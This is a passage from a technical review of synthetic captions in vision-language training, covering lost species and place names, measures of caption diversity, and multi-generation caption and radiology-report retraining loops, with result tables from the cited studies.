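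The Recap-DataComp-1B captions came with a different set of images, which may account for part of the gap. The model trained on alt-text had no captioner's errors to inherit, yet after tuning it wrote the fewest clean captions. It probably did well before tuning because it wrote short captions like its training text, and did worse afterward because it wrote longer ones that its visual training couldn't support. A low rate of clean captions therefore doesn't prove that a model inherited errors. Zhang and colleagues also counted errors without comparing them, so the successors may have repeated the captioner's particular mistakes or only made different ones at a similar rate.

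There is even less evidence about embellishment in the narrower sense of mood, praise and purpose. *Probing the Limits of Stylistic Alignment in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows that developers can tune small models to write humorous or romantic captions, though the improvement levels off quickly. The phrase about excited spectators that Share-Captioner shared with GPT-4V is also an embellishment, which suggests that successors can learn a subjective tone even when nobody intends it. But no published experiment seems to have trained one captioner on embellished captions and another on plain captions of the same pictures, then compared how much each embellished its captions of new pictures.

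Such a test would need a third set of captions, with true visual detail in place of the embellishments, to separate the effect of embellishment from that of length. It would also need pictures that the embellishments don't fit, because a captioner that calls a calm lake serene may have learned what the word means. If it also describes a serene atmosphere in a photograph of a car crash, it has learned only to end captions with that phrase.

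The experiment should also vary the decoding method. If 60 per cent of the training captions for beach scenes end with a remark about the atmosphere, greedy decoding could add such a remark to every beach caption, even if the successor had learned the 60 per cent share exactly.

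## Loss of variety and of specific knowledge

A later model can learn less from an accurate, detailed caption than from the text it replaced. For example, the caption might describe a small bird where the original text said "Western Kingbird". Researchers often describe this as a loss of diversity, but they use "diversity" to mean several different things.

### Four measures

Variety is easiest to measure in the vocabulary of a whole dataset. Researchers count the distinct three-word sequences (trigrams) in a fixed number of captions. The sample size has to stay fixed because a larger sample nearly always contains more distinct trigrams.

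A captioner can have a large vocabulary and still give an image the same caption every time. If it uses wording i for an image with probability p_i, two independently sampled captions of that image differ with probability 1 − Σp_i². Under greedy decoding this probability is zero, because the captioner always produces the same caption for the same image.

The range of concepts is the number of kinds of things that the captions mention, counting synonyms once. Specific knowledge is narrower and covers the names of species, people, places and particular objects. A simple measure of it is the share of images whose captions give the right name.

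Suppose a dataset has photographs of a northern cardinal, a blue jay and a western kingbird, with two captions each. In the first version, both captions are just the bird's name. In the second, a captioner that can't identify the species writes "A red bird on a snowy branch" and "A small red bird perches in a tree" for the cardinal, "A blue bird on a wooden fence" and "A small blue bird stands on a fence" for the jay, and "A yellow bird on a wire" and "A small yellow bird sits on a wire" for the kingbird. In the third, a captioner that can identify the species but uses greedy decoding writes "A northern cardinal on a branch", "A blue jay on a fence" and "A western kingbird on a wire", each twice.

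| Captions | Different words | Chance that two captions of a picture differ | Kinds of thing mentioned | Birds named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 6 | 0% | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Varied descriptions without names | 17 | 100% | 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Names in a fixed sentence | 11 | 0% | 6 | 3 of 3 |

Replacing the bare names with varied descriptions raises three of the measures and reduces the fourth to zero. A developer who only counted words would choose those descriptions, although they contain no names. Noise also raises word and trigram counts. Misspellings, product codes and stray web text all produce new trigrams, so part of alt-text's lead in trigrams does not help a successor model.

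### How a cardinal became a bird

*CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning about synthetic captions losing names. In one of its examples, the web text describes a male Northern Cardinal feeding a fledgling. The synthetic caption, "Two birds sitting on a tree branch", is true but leaves out the species, the sex, the chick and the feeding.

The team trained vision-language models on the same LAION images with different captions. The synthetic captions came from LAION-COCO, a public set of 600 million captions generated by BLIP. Each model joined an image encoder to a language model, and the team trained only the network connecting them. The table shows CIDEr scores, which measure how closely the models' captions for MS-COCO images matched human ones.

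| Training captions | 10 million pairs | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 75.1 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Synthetic | 102.5 | 100.9 | 96.9 |
| Half of each, mixed at random | 90.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| Web text and synthetic caption fused | 107.7 | 112.4 | 115.7 |

At 10 million pairs, the model trained on synthetic captions easily beat the one trained on web text. With more data, the web-text model kept improving while the synthetic-caption model got worse. In the training curves, the benefit of synthetic captions runs out at about 30 million pairs, a twentieth of the size of LAION-COCO.

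MS-COCO also barely penalizes a model for writing "a man" instead of a name, because its human captions are plain sentences about everyday scenes. On SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine skills, the model trained on synthetic captions scored 43.2 per cent, compared with 48.7 for web text and 49.8 for fused captions. On questions about text in the picture, it scored only 12.9 per cent, compared with 34.1 for web text. Fused captions recovered about a third of that loss, scoring 20.0.

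The evidence on names is weaker. Yu and colleagues show examples in which models trained on web text or fused captions identify celebrities, book authors and event locations, while the model trained on synthetic captions writes only general descriptions. They conclude that it had lost these abilities completely, but they don't count how often each model got a name right. The underlying language model did not change during training, so it still contained any information it had about these people. The model trained on synthetic captions did not learn to link faces to names, or perhaps it just did not learn to include names in its descriptions.

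Much of this comes from BLIP's training data, which included MS-COCO and Conceptual Captions, whose developers had replaced the names in web text with general words. A caption about Justin Timberlake at a 2017 festival in Franklin, Tennessee, became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". This made captioners easier to train, but it also took the names out of text that BLIP learned from, and BLIP then wrote hundreds of millions of new captions with the same vagueness.

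To remedy this, the team asked ChatGPT to combine each image's web text and synthetic caption into a well-formed sentence that kept the real-world details. After collecting a million of these sentences, they tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model to do the same job more cheaply. Human judges found its version at least as good as ChatGPT's in 80 of 100 cases. The LLaMA-2 model then processed about 128 million pairs in 12 days on 128 GPUs, and the team kept 120.7 million of the results.

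For a sample of 10 million images, BLIP's captions contained 10 million distinct trigrams, the web text about 55 million and the fused captions 71 million. Length explains some of the difference, because the fused captions average 23 words and BLIP's average nine. But distinct trigrams made up about a third of all trigrams in the fused captions and only a seventh in BLIP's, so BLIP's captions were also more repetitive.

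The model that fuses the two texts isn't given the picture, so it can't check which text is right when they disagree. This may be one reason why GPT-4o judged 14 per cent of the visual details in the fused captions to be wrong in the Tencent comparison. Fusing can also preserve a name only if the web text contains it.

### Richer captions in a less varied dataset

Individual captions can become more informative while the dataset as a whole becomes less varied. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, which compared BLIP-2 captions with the original web text for images from the DataComp pool. The synthetic captions were generally longer, and a larger share of their words described visible things, but across a whole sample they contained fewer distinct trigrams.

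Tuning a captioner on MS-COCO reduced the variety further. The team compared two captioners with and without this tuning, counted the trigrams in a million captions from each, and trained CLIP models on the captions. They tested the CLIP models on ImageNet, where the model must match each picture to one of 1,000 category names, many as narrow as a breed of dog, and on Flickr30K retrieval, where the model must match pictures to full sentences.

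| Captioner | Different trigrams | ImageNet accuracy | Flickr30K retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.72 million | 28.1% | 50.7% |
| BLIP-2 tuned on MS-COCO | 1.97 million | 22.7% | 54.9% |
| OpenCLIP-CoCa | 4.45 million | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| OpenCLIP-CoCa tuned on MS-COCO | 1.81 million | 25.2% | 54.2% |

Tuning made both captioners more useful for retrieval but less useful for classification. It also raised BLIP-2's CIDEr score on a standard captioning test from 80.6 to 119.7, so a developer who chose by that score would have picked the captioner with the smaller vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the loss of variety caused the drop in ImageNet performance, but they can't be sure, because the tuned captioners' text also matched the images less closely, as measured by CLIP.

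For their best dataset, drawn from 128 million candidates, they kept the web text for the 30 per cent of pairs in which text and image matched best. They gave the other images BLIP-2 captions and dropped any pairs that still matched poorly. The combined dataset had more distinct trigrams than the filtered web text alone, with about the same level of noise. A model trained on it beat one trained on the best selection of web text by 2 percentage points on ImageNet and by an average of 4 over 38 tasks.

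The advantage on ImageNet shrank as the data grew. Adding synthetic captions to the best web text brought 2.5 points with a pool of 400 million pairs but only 1.2 points with 1.28 billion, although the gains in retrieval remained large. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that in larger samples, the synthetic captions fell further behind the web text in the number of different nouns and trigrams, as one would expect if a captioner reuses a limited stock of phrases while new ones keep appearing on the web. The second is that the choice of images mattered more at larger sizes. The experiments don't show how much each factor contributed.

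### Seeing without naming

A successor that classifies images poorly may be unable to tell things apart, or may only lack names for them. Two tests in *ALIP* by Yang, Deng and colleagues (2023) help distinguish these possibilities. The team trained one CLIP model on 10 million LAION images with their web text and another on the same number of images with captions by OFA, an early captioner.

The first test was zero-shot classification, in which the model matches pictures to category names without seeing any labelled examples. The second was a linear probe, in which researchers freeze the image encoder and use labelled examples to train a simple classifier on its output, so the model doesn't need to have learned the category names.

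| Test | Trained on web text | Trained on synthetic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, average of ten datasets | 42.3% | 16.5% |
| Linear probe, average of ten datasets | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Zero-shot, models of car | 39.9% | 2.8% |
| Linear probe, models of car | 71.1% | 39.5% |

The model trained on synthetic captions could still tell most things apart. Excluding cars, the linear-probe averages are almost the same, at 72.2 and 71.4 per cent. The model's main failure was in learning which names belonged to which pictures.

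For cars, the image encoder got worse too. OFA presumably described nearly all cars in the same few words. If so, those captions would have given CLIP no training signal for distinguishing one car model from another.

Missing names can't explain the whole fall in zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 78.5 to 57.1 per cent, even though its ten categories are ordinary ones such as frog and truck. The captions' narrow range of wording may have made the model worse at handling any text unlike them.

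Yang and colleagues trained their final system on both web text and OFA's captions, giving less weight to pairs that matched poorly. When they replaced OFA with a version 2.5 times as large, the zero-shot average rose only from 41.7 to 42.0 per cent. They say the larger captioner wrote better captions but still lacked fine detail. OFA could recognise flowers in a picture, for instance, but not their species. The web text may also have hidden some of the benefit of better captions, because it already supplied many of the names.

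### Hashtags and species

Synthetic captions can still improve retrieval but worsen classification, even with a modern captioner and far more data. Meta's *Xray-Visual Models* describes image and video encoders trained on posts from Facebook and Instagram. Captions from an internal captioner improved the matching of videos to text by 6 per cent compared with users' own captions. But training on synthetic captions alone lowered performance by 4 per cent on Kinetics, a test of recognising actions.

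The developers first suspected that the captions' repetitive phrasing had caused the loss on Kinetics. Having a language model rewrite the captions improved retrieval by 4 per cent and ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 per cent. The developers eventually attributed the loss to missing hashtags. A hashtag may name a particular dance, where a captioner writes only that people are dancing. They trained the model on synthetic captions and hashtags with equal weight, which restored the Kinetics score and kept the retrieval gains.

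That recovery is good evidence that the hashtags contained something the captions lacked. The role of repetition is less clear. One passage gives its rate as about 3 per cent, while another gives a rate of less than 1 per cent of captions for repetition, hallucination and excessive length combined. In both, repetition means phrases that recur within a single caption, so neither figure is much help in judging how similar the captions are across the dataset.

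Better instructions can help a captioner with fine detail. In *BioCAP*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs of plants, animals and fungi from the TreeOfLife collection. All the photographs had species labels, which the models trained on alongside the captions. A 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 wrote the captions, and the team varied the input they gave it.

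| Text used in addition to species labels | Species classification | Finding the right text for an image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 30.5% |
| A sentence from Wikipedia about the species | 30.0% | 47.2% |
| Captions from a plain request | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| Captions from a request for distinguishing traits | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| The same, with example captions | 31.8% | 47.5% |
| The same, with example captions and Wikipedia descriptions | 33.8% | 54.7% |

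Captions produced by the plain prompt "describe this image in short" were worse than no captions. Given a photo of a common elbow orchid, the captioner described a bug-like shape on a stick. When it also had the examples and the Wikipedia description, it described small, insect-like flowers on an arching stem. The correct label was available in training in both cases, so a poor caption can do harm even when the dataset keeps the label.

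Guidance affected classification scores more than model size did. Captions from an 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 given full guidance scored 31.7 per cent, higher than captions from the 38-billion-parameter version when it was asked only for traits. A 78-billion-parameter version reached 33.9 per cent, almost the same as the 38-billion one.

People had already identified the organisms, and Zhang and colleagues used those labels to find the Wikipedia descriptions, so their results do not show that a captioner can supply a missing species name. Wikipedia had usable descriptions for only 29.5 per cent of the 447,000 groups of organisms in the full collection. However, adding captions only for species that Wikipedia covered still raised accuracy on the other species from 43.5 to 46.6 per cent, presumably because species share features such as ear spots and tubular flowers.

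### Culture and place

Local names are a harder case, because many have no English Wikipedia page and few appear in a captioner's training data. Gao, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *MELLA*, collected images from popular websites in eight languages, including Arabic, Czech, Korean and Thai. They kept the local-language alt-text for some images. For others, they had GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL write an English description, then machine-translated it into the local language.

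The team tuned vision-language models on each kind of text, then checked how often the models' output included the distinctive words of unseen alt-text, such as the names of local people. They measured fluency with METEOR, a standard score of overlap, here between the output and translated descriptions. The table gives averages over the eight languages.

| Model and training text | Distinctive words recovered | Fluency score |
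|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B, translated captions | 2.3% | 25.0 |
| InternVL2-8B, local alt-text | 7.4% | 1.1 |
| InternVL2-8B, both | 6.4% | 16.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, translated captions | 2.2% | 24.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, local alt-text | 2.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, both | 3.0% | 21.1 |

For InternVL2, alt-text recovered more local words in every language except Thai. The largest gain was in Czech, from 1.8 to 17.7 per cent. For Qwen2-VL, alt-text was better in four languages and worse in the other four. Gao and colleagues conclude that fluent text and cultural knowledge need separate sources. The InternVL2 results support this conclusion much better than the Qwen2-VL results do.

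The test also favours alt-text, because its target words come from alt-text on the same websites. There were only 100 such test images per language. The captioners were instructed not to infer anyone's identity, so the translated captions lacked names. GPT-4o may have recognised some of the people it described in generic terms, such as a man in traditional clothing.

Alt-text also has gaps. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find place names in English web captions and assign them to countries. It covered 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags, in three large datasets, including DataComp-1B. Of the images that could be assigned to a country, 48.0 per cent were from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8 per cent from African countries and 1.8 per cent from South American countries. A country's share correlated closely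 with the size of its economy.

Keeping English alt-text preserves far more knowledge of Ohio than of Peru. Adding other languages changes the balance. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4 per cent.

In the most recent test of cultural detail, *Polytropos*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five vision-language models describe 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, using photographs and catalogue data. An image generator turned each description into a new picture. GPT-4.1-mini then guessed the object's culture from that picture alone.

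It named the recorded culture for 52 per cent of the original photographs and for 55 to 59 per cent of the pictures made from descriptions. The descriptions had apparently made the objects look more typical of their cultures. Curators' texts, which were available for 230 of the objects, did not have this effect. For these objects, it named the culture for 53 per cent of the photographs and 52 per cent of the pictures made from the texts. The gain from the descriptions is small, and only two of the five models showed a gain that chance is unlikely to explain.

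Specific objects were mostly no longer recognisable in the reconstructions. GPT-4.1-mini reported recognising one in 2.67 per cent of the photographs and 0.49 per cent of the reconstructions. The model could seldom recognise an object even from its photograph, so there were few identifications to lose. None of the pictures made from the curators' texts led to a confirmed identification either.

Jiang and colleagues also gave the descriptions themselves to a language model. It claimed to recognise a specific object in 33 per cent of the curators' texts, compared with 8 to 13 per cent of the models' descriptions of the same objects. The gap was much smaller for claims that matched the catalogue, at about 10 per cent of the curators' texts and 5 to 8 per cent of the models' descriptions across the larger set.

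Two individual errors are more informative, because in each a model replaced what was in the image with a plausible general idea. One model described visible yellow lettering as gold. Another described panels of naturally patterned stone as ink on stone and placed them in the "literati painting tradition", a Chinese style of scholarly painting.

Regional differences persisted. For East Asian objects, recognition of the culture rose from 80 per cent with photographs to 86 per cent with reconstructions, and for objects from the Americas it rose from 25 to 33 per cent. Many of the American pieces follow European styles, so the low figures partly reflect how hard it is to identify their culture by eye. The study excluded the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL because only a third of its descriptions passed a check for complete, well-formed English. The study's results may therefore not apply to the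 Qwen family, which writes many of the captions in current use.

None of these tests compares successors trained on current synthetic captions with successors trained on alt-text for the same images from around the world. Suitable test sets exist, including Dollar Street, GeoDE and Google Landmarks, which *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) uses to measure how well models recognise household items and landmarks from different regions.

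### What a better captioner can recover

Some of the losses came from weak captioners. BLIP and OFA wrote short, general sentences, and BLIP was trained on text without names. Newer captioners write much longer captions and recognise more, and some developers, including the Hunyuan team, now ask for names in the captions. The limit of 30 million pairs applied to nine-word captions and to models in which only a connecting network was trained, so it is a poor guide to what current captions can do.

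Other losses will remain however good the captioner is, because the image doesn't contain the missing information. If an image x shows place n with probability P(n|x), even a perfect captioner that names the most likely place is right only with probability max_n P(n|x). For a stretch of sand that could equally be any of 50 beaches, that probability is 2 per cent. A captioner that gets only the pixels therefore has little chance of naming a beach like Siesta Key. Pixels alone often don't reveal dates, events or the names of private individuals either.

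Developers also cause some of the loss by choice. They may use greedy decoding, or forbid a captioner to identify people for privacy or accuracy. These losses don't shrink as captioners improve, but a developer can reverse them by changing a setting or an instruction.

Efforts to reduce hallucination may also make captions less specific. Suppose a captioner is 70 per cent sure that a bird is a western kingbird. If it writes the name every time, 30 per cent of those statements will be wrong, whereas "small bird" will always be right. A filter that counts only wrong details will favour "small bird", and so will preference training that rewards the caption with the fewest errors. To keep the name, the developer also has to reward recall, or give the captioner the original text so that it can be more certain.

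## Experiments that retrain on captions over several generations

Few experiments have run a caption loop for more than two rounds, and the best documented ones had very different results. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2025) retrained a captioner on its own captions until its grammar decayed. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar loop with a model that writes radiology reports, which ended up giving nearly every patient one of a few stock reports. But *VILA²* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had a vision-language model rewrite its own training captions, and the model improved slightly for three rounds.

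In their main caption loops, all three teams kept the original images and changed only the text. The designs otherwise have little in common.

| | Hu and colleagues | He and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 MS-COCO photographs | 9,781 chest X-rays | A 5% sample of the model's web training data |
| Text replaced each round | All captions | All reports | Captions for half the images from one web collection, with the original text kept alongside |
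| Starting weights | Carried over | Reset every generation | Reset every generation |
| Parts trained | The whole model | About 5 million parameters, with the language model frozen | The language model and the connecting network |
| How the model wrote | Beam search, 4 candidates | Beam search, 3 candidates, 80 to 120 tokens | Three prompts for long captions, picked at random |
| Rounds of model-written text | 10 | 4 | 4 |

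The weights each generation starts from affect how to interpret the results. If every generation starts from the same weights, drift can pass from one to the next only through the captions. If the weights carry over, as Hu and colleagues' description implies, each generation also trains the model further on a narrow set of examples, which can damage it even when the captions are good.

### Better matches, worse sentences

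Hu and colleagues used BLIP-2 without first training it on human captions from MS-COCO. In each generation, the model captioned the 1,000 photographs and then trained on those captions for 2,000 steps of 16 examples, or 32 passes through the set. One control model had the same amount of training on human captions. Another had the same amount on synthetic captions, but all of them came from the original BLIP-2 rather than from later generations.

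The team tested each generation on other MS-COCO photographs. By the tenth generation, the recursive model used about 200 more distinct tokens than the control trained on human captions and about 100 more than the control trained on BLIP-2's first captions. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, rose steeply. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives probabilities p_1 to p_N, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_k). A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Over the generations, the captions became more detailed but less grammatical.

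At first, the captions also matched the pictures better. Their CLIP score, which measures the similarity between a caption and its image, peaked in the third generation and for a time exceeded that of the control trained on human captions. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher score to captions that named more objects, since CLIP responds strongly to objects and their properties and only weakly to grammar. A developer who tracked only the CLIP score would have mistaken the first three generations for progress. The captions' overlap with human captions (CIDEr) peaked later, in the fifth generation.

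BLEU-4 fell much more sharply than CIDEr. BLEU-4 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the shares of a caption's sequences of one to four words that also occur in human captions, so broken grammar lowers it quickly. Differences in length and style lower it too. BLIP-2's captions were much longer than those of MS-COCO from the start, and a large gap had opened between the synthetic and human training runs by the first generation. Part of the low score therefore reflects a difference in style that predates the loop.

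The same paper tested the reverse loop, in which the captions stayed fixed and Stable Diffusion trained on its own pictures. These pictures also matched their captions better over time, because they lost background objects and fine details that the captions left out. Their variety, measured by CLIP, fell four times as fast as in a model trained on real photographs. The colours grew more saturated, and pictures of people in various occupations increasingly showed women, although the prompts did not mention gender. When the team reduced the saturation after each generation, the shift towards women reversed for most occupations, which suggests that the stronger colour had contributed to it.

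### Reports that no longer depend on the picture

The report-writing model in He and colleagues' experiment, R2GenGPT, connects an image encoder to the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. The first model was trained on radiologists' reports. Each of the next four was trained only on reports the previous model wrote about the same X-rays.

| Measure | First model | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
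| Reports that are not duplicates | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Different words used | 8,186 | 94 |
| Critical findings detected, average of five kinds | 80% | 8% |
| False reassurance | 13.3% | 40.3% |
| Reports with invented content | About 20% | About 20% |

If the 0.9 per cent share of distinct reports was calculated over all 9,781 X-rays, there were about 88 distinct reports. Reports still averaged about 68 words, so the vocabulary of the whole collection was hardly larger than the word count of a single report. The minimum of 80 tokens probably helped keep them that long. Variation in length fell by 87 per cent, although a healthy chest normally needs a shorter description than one with several problems.

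The five critical findings are a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), fluid around the lungs, fluid inside them, solidified lung tissue and an enlarged heart. By the last generation, the model missed nearly all of them (low recall), but the rate at which it invented findings (hallucination) had barely changed. A filter that checked only for hallucinations would have scored the last generation about as high as the first.

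False reassurance means a report gives the all-clear although the X-ray shows a critical finding. The 40.3 per cent figure is probably a share of all reports. If it were a share of the X-rays with critical findings, it should be much higher, because the last model called about 95 per cent of all X-rays normal.

The paper's figures for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) contradict one another. In one passage, the detection rate falls from 82 to 30 per cent. In another, the model identifies pneumothorax in 34.2 per cent of all images at first and 95.2 per cent at the end. The fall to 30 per cent fits the other results better. If the model had detected 95 per cent of pneumothorax cases, the average over the five findings could not be below 19 per cent, and the rate of invented content would have risen sharply. The share of reports that call the X-ray normal also ends at exactly 95.2 per cent. The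 stock report probably contained the words "no pneumothorax", and the "no" was ignored in one of the counts, though this is only a guess.

The paper gives the starting share of normal reports as 40.1 per cent in the text and 60 per cent in a figure caption. These add up to about 100, so the second may be the share of abnormal reports, mislabelled. The paper also gives the fall in its overall safety score as both 55 and 70 per cent. The score fell from 0.843 to 0.381, which is a fall of 55 per cent. Neither discrepancy affects the finding that the reports lost variety, because that loss is too large to be a labelling error.

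In a text-only experiment from the same paper, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote instructions for patients leaving hospital, based on their real diagnoses and medicines. Those inputs stayed fixed, like the images in a caption loop, while each generation trained on the previous one's instructions. Practical advice, such as when to take a medicine or return for a check, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words, and the overlap between a patient's details and the resulting text almost disappeared. In a related test, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries without knowing which generation had written them. They changed 56.8 per cent of the text by the model trained on real summaries and, on average, 87.6 per cent of the text by the third and fourth generations.

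In these loops, real inputs did not keep the generated text tied to them. Once most of the texts paired with those inputs are alike, a model can reproduce the texts well without using the X-ray or the patient's diagnosis.

### Why vocabulary grew in one loop and vanished in another

Hu and colleagues attribute the growth in BLIP-2's vocabulary to the variety of the photographs. They say that training a model to predict captions from images pushes the variety of the text towards that of the images. But He and colleagues also trained on real images and found the opposite, so this can't be a general rule. It might still hold for everyday photographs, which differ from one another much more than chest X-rays do.

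He and colleagues' text-only experiments offer a useful comparison, because vocabulary shrank in one and grew in another.

| Loop | Starting weights | Decoding | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, photographs | Carried over | Beam search | About 200 tokens above the human-caption control |
| R2GenGPT, X-rays | Reset | Beam search | From 8,186 words to 94 |
| GPT-2, radiology reports without images | Reset | Sampling at temperature 0.7 from the 50 most probable tokens | From 12,078 words to about 200 |
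| Qwen3-8B, eye-clinic records without images | Reset | Sampling at temperature 0.8 from the most probable 95%, with a penalty for repetition | From 11,195 words to 37,456 |

The vocabulary of the eye-clinic records grew, but most of the new words had nothing to do with medicine, and terms for the different kinds of glaucoma became 78.5 per cent rarer. A model's vocabulary can therefore grow because it describes more or because it writes more nonsense, and BLIP-2 seems to have done some of both.

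No experiment has changed these settings one at a time, so what follows is conjecture. The subject matter probably contributed. Radiology reports are formulaic, and for X-rays that look alike to the model, the most probable report is often a normal one. If 30 per cent of such X-rays show fluid around the lungs, beam search will tend to leave the fluid out of all their reports, and the next model will learn that none of these patients has any. By contrast, no single caption is the most probable one for all everyday photographs, because BLIP-2 can already recognise objects such as cats and buses.

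Which parts were trained may also have mattered. In R2GenGPT, training changed only the parts that process the X-ray and pass it to the language model. If those parts learn to pass on nearly the same signal for every X-ray, the frozen language model will write nearly the same fluent report each time. BLIP-2 had no frozen part to keep its grammar intact. All of its weights went through 20,000 training steps over ten generations, or 320 passes over the same 1,000 photographs. Training that long on so few photographs could well have produced odd words and broken sentences. But the control trained for as many steps on BLIP-2's first captions had a smaller vocabulary, so inheritance must have contributed too.

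Decoding is the most plausible reason for the difference between the two text-only loops. GPT-2 sampled from only 50 tokens at each step, which excluded rare words from the next training set. Qwen3-8B sampled from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities added up to 95 per cent, and that group can be very large when probability is spread over many tokens. The repetition penalty pushed it further towards unusual words, which the next generation then learned. However, the models also differed in size and training data. Decoding also can't explain the growth with BLIP-2, which used beam search.

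These results make a loop harder to monitor. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists less uncertainty about the next word and fewer distinct word sequences among the warning signs of collapse. A developer relying on these signs would have caught the two loops in which vocabulary vanished, but could have taken the BLIP-2 and eye-clinic loops for healthy ones, because uncertainty rose in the first and the number of distinct word sequences grew in the second. Counting correct, relevant terms is more reliable, since their number fell in all of He and colleagues' loops where it was measured and the text did not get longer.

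### What slowed the decline

Hu and colleagues tried several changes to their loop. The table gives BLEU-4 after ten generations.

| Setup | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| BLIP-2 and Stable Diffusion both retrained on each other's output | 0.009 |
| BLIP-2 retrained on its own captions | 0.017 |
| The same, with captions sampled at two temperatures | 0.024 |
| Relabelling with a frozen Stable Diffusion | 0.032 |
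| BLIP-2 always trained on the original model's captions | 0.039 |
| Captions by a second, frozen captioner added | 0.071 |

Relabelling is an unusual remedy because it changes the pictures. After BLIP-2 has written its captions, a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion generates a new image for each one, and BLIP-2 trains on the new pairs. If a caption mentions a dog that was not in the photograph, the new picture will probably contain a dog, so the caption becomes true of its image. However, the loop loses its real photographs, which leaves the frozen image generator as its only fixed part. When the generator was trained too, the score was the lowest of all. This agrees with Gao and Li's proof that a text model and an image model lose diversity faster when both update.

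Relabelling still did no better than the control, which was trained repeatedly on BLIP-2's unchanged first captions and scored 0.039. The 0.015 difference between relabelling and plain recursion is also about as large as the variation the paper reports around each score (0.018 and 0.012).

The second captioner, a newer model called MiniCPM, brought the largest improvement. Hu and colleagues attribute this to diversity. But MiniCPM was frozen, so part of the training text came from a source that could not drift, and it may also have written captions closer to the human ones. A fair test of diversity would add a second captioner that also retrains in every round, or compare MiniCPM with a frozen copy of BLIP-2 that supplies the same share of captions. All the scores in the table are very low, and even the best of these models shared few four-word sequences with the human captions.

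The paper also recommends using more computation in decoding, and Xie and Hu's review repeats this as a remedy for models that combine text and images. The supporting experiment varied the number of steps Stable Diffusion took to generate an image. It did not test whether more computation in caption decoding, such as a larger beam, makes a caption loop more stable.

He et al. tested remedies on GPT-2 and on a model that generates X-ray images, but not on the model that writes reports from images. GPT-2 trained on 5,000 radiology reports in each of four rounds. In some versions, a fixed share of these were real reports, newly sampled each round. The team measured perplexity on real reports, where lower is better. The first model scored about 5.4.

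| Training text in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Different words written |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic reports only, growing to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.19 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.09 | 93 |

Training on a mix with 25 per cent real text nearly restored the model's ability to predict real reports. Larger shares helped a little more, with a perplexity of 6.81 at 50 per cent and 6.21 at 75 per cent. Adding more synthetic text made predictions worse, as expected if the extra reports repeated the same faults.

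Mixing in real reports did much less for the variety of the model's writing. With a quarter real reports, the model used 43 different words, fewer than the 62 it used with none. The first model had used 6,025 or 3,611, depending on the passage. The drop is surprising because the training set included 1,250 real reports with a rich vocabulary every time, and the counts may come from a small sample of output. If they are right, a model can still recognise varied text after it has stopped producing it. Producing varied text matters more in a caption loop, because the next generation trains on what the model writes.

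The filter used a larger version of GPT-2 to turn each report into a list of numbers, so that similar reports had similar numbers. It kept the three quarters of synthetic reports closest to real ones, and favoured the half of real reports furthest from the average, to preserve unusual cases. Filtering more than doubled the vocabulary, from 43 to 93 words, but the model had still lost about 98 per cent of its words. He and colleagues' conclusion that mixing and filtering effectively preserve diversity is therefore too generous. The test also can't show which of the two selection rules helped.

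Filtering worked better in their X-ray image generator. When a quarter of the training images were real, it improved image quality by 40 per cent, nearly matching the result with half real images and no filter. But neither filter would be enough for captions. A report that finds nothing wrong closely resembles thousands of real ones, so a comparison with real text will pass it even if the X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The filter has to check the report against the image to catch that error.

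### Loops that improve the captioner

Fang and colleagues at Nvidia tried to improve a model called VILA. They trained a first version on web images with their original text, then on a smaller set of instructions and answers about images. This version wrote long captions for half of the sampled images from COYO, a web collection whose original captions average 12 words. They then trained a new VILA from the beginning on both the original text and the new captions, followed by the same instruction data. The new VILA wrote the captions for the next round.

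The table shows caption length and a simple average of scores on the paper's eight main tests, most of which involve answering questions about images.

| Version | Average caption length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 12 words | 61.6 |
| Round 1 | 101 words | 63.0 |
| Round 2 | 117 words | 63.2 |
| Round 3 | 127 words | 63.4 |
| Round 4 | 126 words | 63.3 |

About three quarters of the improvement came in the first round, when long descriptions were added to the brief web text. The next two rounds together added 0.4 points, and the fourth added nothing. Two extra passes over the original data left the scores almost unchanged, so longer training does not explain the gain. On a separate test where the model judges statements such as "the cow is ahead of the person", accuracy rose in each of the first three rounds, from 73.5 to 77.4 per cent.

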